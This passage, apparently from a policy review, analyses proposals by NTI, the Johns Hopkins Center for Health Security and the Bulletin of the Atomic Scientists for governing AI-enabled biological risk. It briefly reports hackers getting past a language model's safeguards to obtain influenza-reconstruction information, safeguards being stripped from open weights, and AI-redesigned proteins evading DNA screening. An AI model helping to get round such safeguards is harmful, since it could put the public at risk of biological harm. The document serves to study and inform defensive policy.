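*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) is the most detailed of the proposals made since the forum began. It sets out how to decide who may use which biological AI tools. Carter and Butchello began with six interviews about existing access controls, then consulted 15 more people and held a workshop on a full draft. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, paid for the work, and Claire Qureshi of Sentinel Bio sits on the forum.

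A developer can release a model's code, the data used to train it, and its weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with the code and weights has a working model. Someone without the weights can still train an equivalent model if they have the code, the data, and enough computing power. People who have the full model can remove its safeguards and pass the model on.

The alternative is to keep the model on a host's computers and let people send it requests through an application programming interface (API). The host can then watch for unusual requests, refuse some of them and cut users off. Carter and Butchello would therefore let more people use a tool through an API than download it.

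| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Broad model of protein or DNA sequences that nobody has validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy that can evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
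| 4, high | Learned from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new experiments to validate it | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

An institutional email address might be enough to make someone a "legitimate user." To show a reason for access, people would also have to prove their identity, perhaps in a video call, and show some link to the scientific community, such as publications. For a specific project, the host would check grant documents or contact a colleague. People who downloaded a level 2 model could share it only with other legitimate users, and those with a level 3 or 4 model could not share it at all.

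Developers would choose the risk level by asking what harm their tool could help someone do. They would then consider a higher level if the tool uses new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything known, or works across many organisms. Carter and Butchello also refer developers to the seven "experiments of concern" from 2004. They acknowledge that there is no established way to assign the levels, and that many developers have no biosecurity expert to ask. Two careful laboratories could easily assign different levels to similar tools.

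The checks could also shut out legitimate researchers, because tests of legitimacy tend to favor staff at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Several interviewees wanted flexible criteria for this reason, and one wanted a person rather than software to make the decision. Providing access through an API might partly offset the problem, since users wouldn't need powerful computers or much programming skill.

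Running the checks also takes staff. Carter and Butchello doubt that every small laboratory could keep up even the simple registration for level 2, so they want funders to support shared platforms that would handle it for the laboratories. Even at level 4, the checks they propose are weaker than the ones DNA suppliers make on high-risk orders. The difference may be reasonable, because a design tool produces only information, while a supplier ships physical material.

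The scheme could fail if people can train a similar model from public data. Jaime Yassif, who led NTI's biosecurity team when it wrote the 2023 report, argues in an early 2026 post for NTI that removing pathogen data already online would be futile and would harm public health. But scientists have yet to generate most of the data that future models will need, so there is still time to decide who gets it. Nobody has settled whether the controls should cover only data on human pathogens or much more of biology.

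### The 3 percent figure

NTI has supported its case with the claim that fewer than 3 percent of biological AI models have safeguards. The figure comes from the research organization Epoch AI, whose *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) presented a dataset of just over 360 models. Three percent of that is about 11 models. Epoch AI's later *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* adds releases since September 2024 and brings the total to 1,196, so the earlier percentage describes a set less than a third of the size. Sentinel Bio funded this research too.

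The figure is easy to misread even for the models it covers. Knowing whether developers report safeguards reveals little about what their models can do. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a forum post, describes this gap. Many of the models may not need safeguards. Under NTI's framework, developers would give everyone access to level 1 tools without conditions, and Carter and Butchello expect fewer tools at the two higher levels than at the lower ones.

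The share of high-risk tools that have safeguards would be a more useful figure. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found that potentially dangerous tools are as easy to obtain as harmless ones, which supports NTI's concern better than the 3 percent does.

### A signed record of each design

A DNA supplier normally sees a sequence and a customer's name, but not how the customer arrived at the sequence. That matters more now that researchers have used AI to redesign harmful proteins so that screening software misses some of them. NTI has proposed a standard record that would accompany a sequence and show how someone generated or modified it. In September 2026, NTI described a prototype it had built with the company Lattice Automation. The prototype signs the record with a cryptographic key, which lets the supplier check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it since.

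But a valid signature does not prove that the original entries were true, and someone with bad intentions could use a tool that keeps no record. At first, the system would probably be most useful for helping suppliers clear legitimate orders. It could expose suspicious orders only if records became so common that a missing one stood out.

NTI has also developed a way to screen what people enter into a protein-design tool. This could stop a dangerous request before there is a design to trace, but only where the host controls the tool, because someone running a downloaded copy could switch the screening off.

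### The horizon scans

NTI plans to publish a forecast of the technology every six months. The first, *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (Teran, 2026), drew on interviews and discussions with 21 experts in late 2025. Some of the doubts from 2023 already looked dated, as leading language models were outscoring expert virologists on written questions in the experts' own specialties. Teran thought the most important trend was the use of language models to run biological tools, which could let people without specialist training use those tools.

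The experts still disagreed about whether AI models of DNA were revolutionary or underwhelming. Some thought biologists already had enough data and needed only smarter models to make sense of it, while others thought the data was too messy and incomplete for AI to make great leaps.

The second scan, *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), came out that spring. It described progress since the first as steady and incremental, and the experts reported more refinement than fundamental change. Automated laboratories could run particular workflows but not the range of tasks a human researcher handles. NTI nonetheless promoted the scan under a headline about "accelerating capabilities" that required urgent oversight.

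A postscript on models released after the interviews ended gives the headline more support. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, solved 30 percent of the bioinformatics problems that a panel of experts had failed to solve. Anthropic gave only vetted cybersecurity partners access to the model because it was so good at finding software flaws. Reports of unauthorized access appeared within days, which suggests that managed access may not contain a dangerous biological tool.

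### Comparing tests of AI models

The forum's newest working group is trying to make tests of AI models' biological abilities easier to compare. NTI launched the group in the summer of 2026 with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization. SecureBio provides technical advice. According to NTI, the participants come from organizations that develop or run such tests in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States.

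Developers use these tests to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards or tighter access. But two testers may get different results from the same model if, for example, one lets it reason for longer or gives it extra software tools. Published reports often leave out such details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) assessed the reports on three models from that spring against a checklist called STREAM. On a test about laboratory protocols, the report on OpenAI's o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied. The report on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro met no more than 5 of 19 on any test.

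NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of study. Capability evaluations measure how well an AI system does on set tasks, safeguard evaluations check whether its controls stop it from giving harmful help, and uplift studies compare how people perform with and without AI. People can easily misinterpret the results of all three. If a chatbot refuses to answer, its safeguards may be working, but the underlying model may still be able to answer. A low score can mean that the tester failed to draw out the model's full ability.

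The organizers state that none of these studies directly measures biological risk. Estimating risk from a score requires specifying who the attacker is and which steps the attacker would otherwise fail, which is the same reasoning as in Sandberg and Nelson's chain.

The group plans to produce a research agenda, a common classification of tests and a template for reporting results. It will also ask participants how they would respond to the same finding, to see whether they differ over the evidence, the likely attacker or how much risk they accept. Several experts told Teran that the field had produced many measurements without first deciding how much risk was too much, a serious gap that leaves governments unsure what to do with the results.

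The group does not publish its membership, its participants may discuss only public information, and it will not test or certify any model. These rules probably make it easier for Chinese and American organizations to meet at all. They also prevent the group from checking the unpublished results that companies may use to make decisions.

SecureBio could help governments adopt the group's methods. It announced in February 2026 that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop biological tests, after a contract with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio, 2026). This work also gives SecureBio a stake in the standards it is advising on.

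### What others have adopted

Access controls are the part of NTI's program closest to existing practice, but many of the examples predate its framework. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of its protein model AlphaFold 3 online but gives the weights only to noncommercial users. The company EvolutionaryScale offered its largest protein model through an API and released a smaller one openly. Carter and Butchello cite both as precedents and note that companies often consider security and possible misuse when deciding how to provide access.

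The closest match is at the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. CEPI is building a collection of data and AI tools called the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, and plans to set access to each item according to how easily someone could misuse it. CEPI says its approach builds on work by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Andrew Hebbeler, who works at CEPI, belongs to the forum and signed the 2025 statement, so NTI may have had some influence, but CEPI could have reached the same idea independently.

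NTI is still looking for institutions to put its own version into practice. Its *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models*, a presentation on the National Academies' website, asks journals to write managed access into their policies and government science funders to support platforms that offer it. According to Yassif's post, NTI's next steps are to define the risk levels more clearly and find partners for a platform to demonstrate that the system works.

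## The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its advice to governments

While NTI has mostly worked on safeguards that developers and funders could adopt voluntarily, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has put more of its effort into advising governments on what to make mandatory. AI might contribute to many kinds of biological harm, and the Center began by advising governments to focus first on the kind that could cause a pandemic.

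The Center thinks governments must address at least two harms. One is that AI could make it much faster or simpler to bring back dangerous viruses, such as smallpox, that are extinct or exist only in laboratories. The other is that AI could make it substantially easier to create new variants of pathogens, or entirely new biological agents. Both harms involve only agents that could start a pandemic among people, animals, or plants.

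This priority excludes biological weapons that do not spread from person to person, such as the anthrax in the 2001 letters. The Center accepts that these weapons could cause mass casualties and deserve attention. But they harm only the people exposed, while a pandemic might be impossible to stop once it began. The priority is reasonable when few people know how to test AI models for biological dangers. It also means that the Center's advice is mainly about a kind of attack that no terrorist has yet carried out.

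### The November 2023 meeting

The Center set this priority at its first large meeting on the subject. On November 29, 2023, a month after President Biden signed the executive order on AI, it brought together 51 people for five hours, most of them at a Washington hotel. The Center's report, *Advancing Governance Models for Frontier for AIxBio* (2023), includes the agenda and the participants' names. Nineteen worked for the US government, ten of them in White House offices, and four officials from the British Cabinet Office joined remotely. Nine came from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of the others worked at the Center, RAND or universities.

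The Center asked them what the law should require beyond Biden's order and how to hold developers accountable. They concentrated on large general-purpose models and spent little time on biological design tools, which NTI had described a month earlier as the larger gap.

The Center stated that the four conclusions it published were its own views, so the companies' attendance does not show that they agreed. It put pandemics first, and it wanted the government to block the release of highly capable models until independent testers had checked them for pandemic risks and developers had dealt with any the testers found. It asked for a way to share sensitive findings quickly among companies, officials and biosecurity experts. It also proposed a liability law that would set a standard of care for developers and give some legal protection to those who met it. The law could override conflicting state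 laws, which would have given companies a reason to support it.

In a footnote, the Center acknowledged that it was "still unclear" how much these models would lower the barriers to making biological weapons. It thought governments should require safety measures anyway, while research on the question continued.

### Which abilities to test for

In June 2024 the Center released a preprint on what biosecurity tests of AI models should measure, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024). Many existing tests measured whether a chatbot helped people plan a biological attack. Pannu and colleagues considered this criterion too vague and too narrow, because it ignores accidents and is hard to apply to models that work with DNA sequences instead of answering questions. Two small trials had found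 no statistically significant benefit to would-be planners, but Pannu and colleagues did not think these results could predict what later models would do.

They also compared what 12 AI developers had made public by mid-March 2024. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had described in detail how they approached biological testing and which results would trigger further action. Four others said they did some testing but gave few details. The remaining six had published nothing.

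Pannu and colleagues recommended testing AI models for dangerous abilities, whatever the pathogen. Governments often regulate laboratories with lists of named organisms, which keeps the rules clear. But a model might design something that is not on any list, and biologists increasingly combine parts of different organisms. The preprint therefore started from seven categories in the federal policy on dual-use research and gave examples of AI abilities that would fall under each. Most of the categories resemble the "experiments of concern" from 2004. One that was not on the 2004 list is recreating an extinct pathogen, the first of the two harms the Center named.

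Such a list gives testers a starting point, but Pannu and colleagues left to later work how to measure each ability and what level is too high. Some of their examples involved toxins, which cannot start a pandemic, so the list was broader than the Center's own priority.

### The case for mandatory evaluation

Two months later the Center proposed a law. In the *Science* article *AI and biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024) asked governments to evaluate the most advanced biological models before release. In the United States, a federal agency would arrange an independent evaluation and could impose safeguards, such as limits on who may use a model. The rules would cover companies as well as scientists with government grants.

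More than 100 people, many of them academic developers of these models, had already promised to test their work before releasing it. Bloomfield and colleagues welcomed the promise but pointed out that nobody relies on voluntary agreements to keep live Ebola virus safe. Academics are under pressure to publish quickly, and many who build biological models know little about biosecurity.

The proposal covered models trained with very large amounts of both computing power and biological data. It also covered models trained with less computing power on especially sensitive data that is not widely available, such as new data linking the genes of viruses to their capacity for pandemic spread.

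For the first class, Bloomfield and colleagues suggested an example threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, which they took from Biden's order. But the order set a separate threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The Center's example was a thousand times higher, so adopting it would have exempted many models that the order required developers to report.

Evaluators would avoid dangerous experiments by using substitutes. To find out whether AI-controlled robots could build a deadly virus, for instance, they might test whether the robots could build a harmless one. Officials would decide in advance which results would be worrying, and would start by presuming that models should stay open.

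Bloomfield and colleagues conceded in the article that biological models at the time "may not be able to substantially contribute" to creating pandemic pathogens, and they expected existing models to pass the tests. They argued for acting because scientists could already produce good data on what makes pathogens dangerous, and would soon be able to produce much more of it at lower cost. Anita Cicero, the Center's deputy director and a co-author, told TIME that the risks could materialize "within the next 20 years, and maybe even much less," a range too wide to give governments much help in deciding how urgently to act.

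Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) reports an objection to the Center's position from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, who argued that researchers must understand what biological models can do before anyone regulates them. Cicero replied that people should listen to what AI developers expect from the next generation of models. This was not a very strong answer, since developers have an interest in making their products sound powerful. A better answer is that mandatory testing would produce some of the knowledge Ouagrham-Gormley wanted. Her objection is stronger against restrictions than against tests, and the Center was proposing both.

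Bloomfield and colleagues also described a case that influenced the Center's later work. The developers of Evo, an AI model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, and then published the model's weights. Within weeks, other scientists had fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on viruses that infect humans. The episode showed that a developer cannot keep a subject out of an open model if other people can get the data and add it back. It did not show that anyone could make Evo dangerous, because the viruses were harmless.

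### From the 2024 election to the 2025 paper

In November 2024, Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues from the Center and RAND published *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* in *Nature*. The paper opens with tests at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers were checking how well OpenAI's GPT-4o could help people with routine laboratory tasks such as growing cells. Pannu and colleagues considered this one of only a handful of such efforts, and urged governments to decide more quickly which risks mattered most and what would count as adequate testing. The next month, the Center's *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* advised the US AI Safety Institute to develop a standard set of tests, ways to check that safeguards work, and tools for finding highly sensitive data in a model's training set.

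By then Donald Trump had won the presidential election. In January 2025 his administration revoked Biden's order, which ended the requirement to report large biological models. The European Union's AI Act did not replace the requirement, because it exempts models used only for scientific research.

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues published a revised version of the preprint in a journal that May. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* focused on models trained on biological data and put more emphasis on diseases that spread. It acknowledged that ordinary biosafety practice pays more attention to common, smaller accidents. It also reported that scientists had fully achieved and validated only one of the AI abilities on its list, designing viral variants that can evade immunity.

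Pannu and colleagues argued that testing would be worthwhile even if it showed that most models lacked these abilities. But checking a dangerous design means making it in a laboratory, which could cause an accident. Harmless substitutes avoid that danger, but testers then have to show that success with the substitute predicts success with the real thing.

### The 2025 testimony

On December 17, 2025, Jassi Pannu, the lead author of several of these papers, testified before a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Pannu is a physician and a senior scholar at the Center, but was speaking personally and not for the university. Pannu (2025), in *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD*, asked Congress to:

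- authorize the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, to define which biological models pose a risk to society;
- fund CAISI to follow the benefits and risks of language models, AI agents and laboratory robots;
- have the White House science office write a framework for controlling sensitive biological data;
- make sure that new federal biosafety rules cover organisms and toxins designed with AI;
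- pass a law on gene synthesis.

The request about biosafety rules addresses a gap in the existing federal guidelines, which assume that a researcher chooses each genetic change and can therefore say in advance how risky the work is. With generative AI, the model proposes the changes, and it may draw on anything in its training data. Pannu wanted the rules to specify when a human biosafety expert must review the model's design.

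The testimony was more cautious about regulation than the 2024 article in *Science*. Pannu asked CAISI to begin with definitions and test methods, and thought a model able to design working viruses might later justify binding rules, such as a ban on publishing its weights. The subcommittee's chairman, John Joyce, also a physician, seemed open to the concern. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*, he praised the administration's efforts but said the government must keep checking whether existing safeguards are adequate.

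### The proposal to control biological data

The Center's most ambitious proposal, on governing biological data, appeared in *Science* on February 5, 2026, as "Biological data governance in an age of AI." *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026) traces the idea to a 2025 meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for early genetic engineering. An overlapping team gave the details in a companion paper, and on March 12 the Center published "Risk-Based Categorization and Governance of Biological Data in AI Systems."

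The case for controlling data is based on biological models' need for large amounts of it. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies expect this need to continue because scientists do not know the underlying rules of much of biology and so cannot program them. The most useful data on pathogens is expensive and takes expertise to produce, while computing power and code are widely available. The companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), therefore suggests that data may be one of the best places to intervene.

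The proposal cites three results. The protein model ESM3 did noticeably worse on tests about viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, as they had with Evo, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Researchers who helped write the proposal then fine-tuned Evo 2 on human viruses. The fine-tuned model was better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

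The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it. Each level adds to the controls of the previous one.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below | None, though monitoring is optional |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
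| 2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity and a physical security key |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility and virulence, in virus families likely to infect people | Approval for each use, inside a secure research environment |
| 4 | How to make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the natural forms | Advance screening and the strictest monitoring |

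In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data instead of downloading a copy, and staff check the results before releasing them. Medical researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England. For the most hazardous data, Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop researchers from taking the weights of models they train there. They acknowledge that the existing examples do not involve training large AI models, which takes far more computing power.

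The rules would apply only to new data. Pannu told Axios that "legitimate researchers should have access," but that people should not post such data where nobody can track who downloads it (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). According to both the companion paper and Pannu's testimony, the researchers at the Asilomar anniversary endorsed controls on sensitive data in general. Axios overstated their support when it reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework.

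The evidence supports some parts of the proposal better than others. The Evo 2 experiment shows that viral data matters, but it used ordinary genetic sequences. New data of this kind falls under level 1, where controls are light, and a great deal of older data is already public. The strictest levels mainly cover functional data, which records what a virus does, such as how well it binds to human cells. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that models need this data for the most dangerous tasks because a virus's behavior is so hard to predict from its genes alone. They acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would have to be revised if such models became good enough.

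### Why most data would stay open

Bloomfield and colleagues put the vast majority of biological data at level 0 because open data speeds up discovery and lets scientists check each other's work. They also think controlling a small amount of data could make it safer to publish AI models openly. If nobody can easily obtain the data needed to fine-tune a model for harmful purposes, its developers have less reason to keep the weights private.

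Level 1 could include newly sequenced genomes from any virus that infects animals, plants or fungi, which covers a large part of routine work in virology. Its controls are fairly mild, but many virologists would have to follow them.

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak, because sharing data quickly can save lives. This exception is necessary but hard to design. In the first days of an outbreak, nobody may know whether it is significant, and a slow decision could delay work on tests and vaccines. Any data scientists release during the emergency will also stay public after it ends.

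### Who would decide

Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics to write the rules. A project's lead scientist would choose a level before collecting any data, preferably using a simple tool from the board. A local or regional committee would review the choice by a fixed deadline. The board would handle the more worrying kinds of experiment itself, and scientists could appeal to a separate body.

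Much of this design responds to problems with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which both funds research and oversees its safety. Bloomfield and colleagues think that a funder and the scientists it supports are too close to judge these risks objectively. NIH safety rules also generally bind only institutions that take its money, which leaves out much of the private sector, whereas the new rules would cover everyone. If Congress is slow to act, Bloomfield and colleagues would accept an NIH version as a temporary substitute.

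The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* recommends a "Web of Biological Data," run by the Department of Energy, that would give researchers a single place to find high-quality data. The proposal included tiers of access, and Pannu urged Congress to pass legislation based on it. Such legislation may be politically easier to pass than a bill creating a new regulator, because its main purpose would be to supply AI developers with more data.

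### Enforcement and cost to research

Enforcement would require new law. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States has no single federal law on biosafety and biosecurity, and that the only enforceable legal penalties come from a program covering listed organisms and toxins. Even a strong American law would have limited reach, because a laboratory in another country could publish similar data for anyone to download. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the system can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They expect countries to cooperate out of self-interest but do not explain how to bring this about.

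Some of the technical controls are also unproven. Hidden markers in a dataset could help officials trace a leak, but they are hard to preserve through editing or laboratory work. Hiding sensitive data from the researchers using it "may be very difficult or impossible," according to the paper. Software that recognizes people by how they type would need months of observation for each user.

The likely burden on research is easier to judge, because scientists have used a similar system. NIH committees decide who may see certain human genetic data, and they can take months to answer. Researchers have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or intended to discourage particular lines of work, and appeals are difficult or impossible. The new proposal includes deadlines and appeals in direct response to these problems. Secure research environments would add expense, so Bloomfield and colleagues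 want Congress to pay for a shared one, with user fees covering some of the running costs.

The rules might also be harder to apply than intended. The paper criticizes earlier policies as too vague because they asked scientists whether a dangerous result was "reasonably anticipated," but its own definitions of levels 1 to 4 all use the same phrase. It says the board would have to replace these definitions with specific virus families, types of data and quantities. Until that happens, it is hard to estimate how many projects the rules would affect.

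The White House has so far taken a lighter approach. Under its July 2026 policy on high-risk biological research, its science office will convene an interagency group to monitor developments in AI and biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

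## The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and the Doomsday Clock

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists writes for the public, while the Johns Hopkins Center writes mainly for officials. Newspapers in many countries report the Bulletin's warnings every January, when it announces the setting of its Doomsday Clock. In 2024 the board that sets the Clock began to warn about AI and biology together. The board combines nuclear war, climate change, disease and AI into a single number, so readers can learn very little about AI from the setting and more from the reasons the board publishes with it.

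### Who sets the Clock

Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's editor, was solely responsible for setting the Clock for its first 26 years. He consulted scientists and policy experts around the world and explained his decisions in the magazine, according to UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained*. After he died in 1973, the job passed to a board, which the Bulletin reorganized in 2008 as the Science and Security Board.

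That board now has 18 members and meets twice a year. Its members consult colleagues in a range of fields and ask for the views of the Board of Sponsors, a separate group that included eight Nobel laureates in 2026.

The Bulletin's Science and Security Board has more expertise in biology than in AI. *Science and Security Board*, a list of members from Rachel Bronson's time as chief executive, includes the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, the public health specialist Suzet McKinney, and Asha George, who runs the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. Herb Lin works on cybersecurity, and Robert Latiff, a retired Air Force general, writes about technology in war. None of the 18 biographies mentions research on AI itself.

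The board has no formula for setting the clock. Bronson told The Walrus, in *The Doomsday Clock*, that nobody gets the time by feeding data into a computer. A Bulletin representative told Esquire Singapore, in *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock*, that the experts have to "set aside all nuance" and decide whether things are getting better, getting worse or staying the same. They then give their reasons in prose, without scoring each danger separately.

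### How AI and biology came together

The table summarizes what the board wrote about AI in the main text of each statement from 2024 on. For 2023 it uses the press release.

| Year | Seconds to midnight | AI and biology | AI and weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 90 (previously 100) | No mention of AI | No mention of AI |
| 2024 | 90 | Language models could help people without the know-how to obtain and use harmful agents | Weapons that choose their own targets; AI in control of nuclear weapons |
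| 2025 | 89 | Terrorists or countries could design weapons that have no countermeasures | AI in targeting in Ukraine and the Middle East; machines' part in nuclear decisions |
| 2026 | 85 | AI could help design pathogens that people have no effective defenses against | AI throughout the American, Russian and Chinese militaries, including nuclear command |

In January 2023 the war in Ukraine also shaped the board's worries about biological threats. Russia had falsely accused Ukraine of planning to use biological weapons, and in *A time of unprecedented danger* (2023) the board feared that Russia might be thinking of using them itself. The Bulletin also noted in its release that pathogens had never been easier to obtain and modify, but presented this as a cause of laboratory accidents.

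A year later, the Bulletin's *2024 Doomsday Clock Statement* connected the two subjects. The "one issue of special concern" it identified in biology was that AI and biotechnology together "may radically empower individuals to misuse biology." This was the first of Sandbrink's two routes to harm, in which a language model gives more people access to known dangers.

The board gave its evidence in a longer companion article, the Bulletin's *The expanding scope of biological threats* (2024). It thought the danger had become "far more apparent" in the previous six months, when NTI published its first AI report and President Biden signed his executive order. It judged that, for the time being, AI was more likely to help someone acquire a known agent than create a new one. It also cited research in which hackers got past a language model's safeguards and obtained "nearly all key information needed"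 to make the 1918 influenza virus. The board concluded from this that openness about how AI models work, which others were demanding from developers, might be a bad idea in the life sciences.

That research concerned information, so it supports a narrower claim than the main statement, which was about people who could "identify, acquire, and deploy" an agent.

The main statement was also imprecise in describing Biden's order as not legally binding, since the order required developers to report some large models. The companion article was more precise and applied the phrase only to the standards for DNA screening.

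In 2025 the board began to emphasize design more than access. In its main statement, which Countercurrents republished as *Closer than ever* (2025), the board warned that AI had increased the risk of biological weapons with no countermeasures, and it now mentioned countries as well as terrorists. This danger is more severe than the one it described in 2024, and the main text gives no evidence for the change. The concern about access returned in the Bulletin's longer article on biology in 2026.

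In 2024 the board warned about putting AI in control of nuclear weapons, and by 2025 it was also worried about AI that only advises on nuclear decisions. Dombovari (2025), in *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight*, quotes Lin asking how far AI should support these decisions, "if at all," even if a human always has the final say.

### The 2026 statement

On January 27, 2026, the board moved the Clock forward four seconds and blamed a failure of leadership, above all in the United States, Russia and China. The Bulletin's *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* begins with nuclear risk, including the coming end of New START and three conflicts that involved nuclear powers. AI appears later, in passages on biology, military systems and disinformation.

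The board listed four biological concerns, including AI and "mirror life." Many of the molecules in living things could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, but nearly all life uses the same form of each. A mirror cell would be made entirely of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned that predators and immune systems might be unable to control such a cell, so it could spread through most ecosystems and kill people, animals and plants on a huge scale. They asked researchers not to make one unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. Curiosity had led some scientists to propose making mirror cells, and the board did not present AI as the cause of the danger.

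The Bulletin's *The biosecurity outlook* (2026) reports that language models and biological design tools grew "exponentially" in power over the year. It cites improved protein-design tools and AI models that can design working viruses. The board thought the risk had risen because the tools had few safeguards and attackers benefit from surprise. The board also said that companies had few if any incentives to prioritize safety.

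The point about safeguards is more accurate for design tools than for chatbots, as NTI had found in 2023. The article treats the two together and gives no measurements to support the word "exponentially."

The other two concerns were state weapons programs and the decline of American public health. The board thought the norms against biological weapons had weakened, and it complained that governments had done nothing meaningful to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention in its fiftieth year. But it suggested that public health was the most immediate of the four concerns. The United States had cut research, disease monitoring and staff, which would make any outbreak harder to stop, whether it began with an AI-designed virus or with bird flu.

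In *Disruptive technologies* (2026), the Bulletin's longer article on technology, the board considered the military use of AI for logistics and planning relatively harmless. It worried more about AI in command and control, especially of nuclear weapons. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, had said that a human would always make the final decision but that AI might become part of the systems that inform that decision. The board replied that relying too heavily on "black-box" systems, whose workings their users cannot inspect, could be seriously dangerous even with a human in the loop.

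The board asked governments to prevent the creation of mirror life through international agreements and national rules. It also asked them to cooperate on "meaningful measures" against the use of AI to create biological threats, and urged the United States, Russia and China to discuss "meaningful guidelines" for military AI. It did not specify what the measures or guidelines should contain. NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center published far more detailed proposals that year. The board's most specific request on biology, to restore support for American public health to its 2024 level, was unrelated to AI.

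### Problems with the Clock

The Clock's biggest weakness is that nobody can test it. The board does not attach a probability or a date to a setting, so a peaceful year at 85 seconds neither confirms nor refutes the setting. Righetti's estimate of the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic also rests on judgment, but reviewers could answer it with lower numbers, which they cannot do with a Clock setting.

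The Bulletin answers that the Clock isn't a measurement. Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's president, calls it "really a metaphor" and a call to action in UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026). Daniel Holz, the physicist who chairs the board, told Dombovari that the Clock is meant to start a global conversation. This defense is fair, but the Bulletin isn't always consistent with it. Its statements also call the Clock an "indicator of the world's vulnerability," and in 2025 the board moved it by a single second, which suggests a precision the method can't provide.

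The Clock's scale is part of the trouble. The Clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight at the end of the Cold War, and the Bulletin has since switched from counting minutes to counting seconds, as the Associated Press reported in Arab News' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight*. Between January 2023 and January 2026 it moved five seconds in total, which would hardly show on a scale of minutes.

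The board also combines dangers that have little in common. The representative who spoke to Esquire Singapore acknowledged that this is difficult, because a leading climate scientist may know very little about other fields, and said the solution was to have all the experts there to debate. Debate can correct individual mistakes, but it can't produce a common unit for nuclear war and AI. Asking only whether things are better or worse doesn't avoid the problem. If AI became more dangerous in a year when nuclear tensions eased, the board would have to decide which mattered more, and readers would see only the result.

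Readers can therefore attribute the Clock's setting to almost any cause. In 2024, when the Clock did not move, the Manila Times ran an editorial headed *World on the edge of midnight, thanks to AI*, although the board's reasons began with Ukraine and nuclear arsenals. Live Science's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks 4 seconds closer to midnight* (2026) named unregulated AI and mirror life in its headline, and both were among the board's reasons that year. But Bell's summary of nuclear risk was that "nothing in 2025 trended in the right direction" (Taipei Times, 2026), and the board had plenty of grounds to move the Clock without AI.

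The board can also seem to use the Clock only to warn. The 2026 change was the third move toward midnight in four years, and when the Clock stayed still in 2024, the board told readers that this did not mean the world was safer. The Bulletin replies that it wants to prompt action, not spread fear, and that the Clock can move backward, as it did at the end of the Cold War, when it was set to 17 minutes to midnight. The board may simply be right that the world has become less safe, since several of the nuclear dangers it cites, such as the collapse of arms control treaties, are matters of fact.

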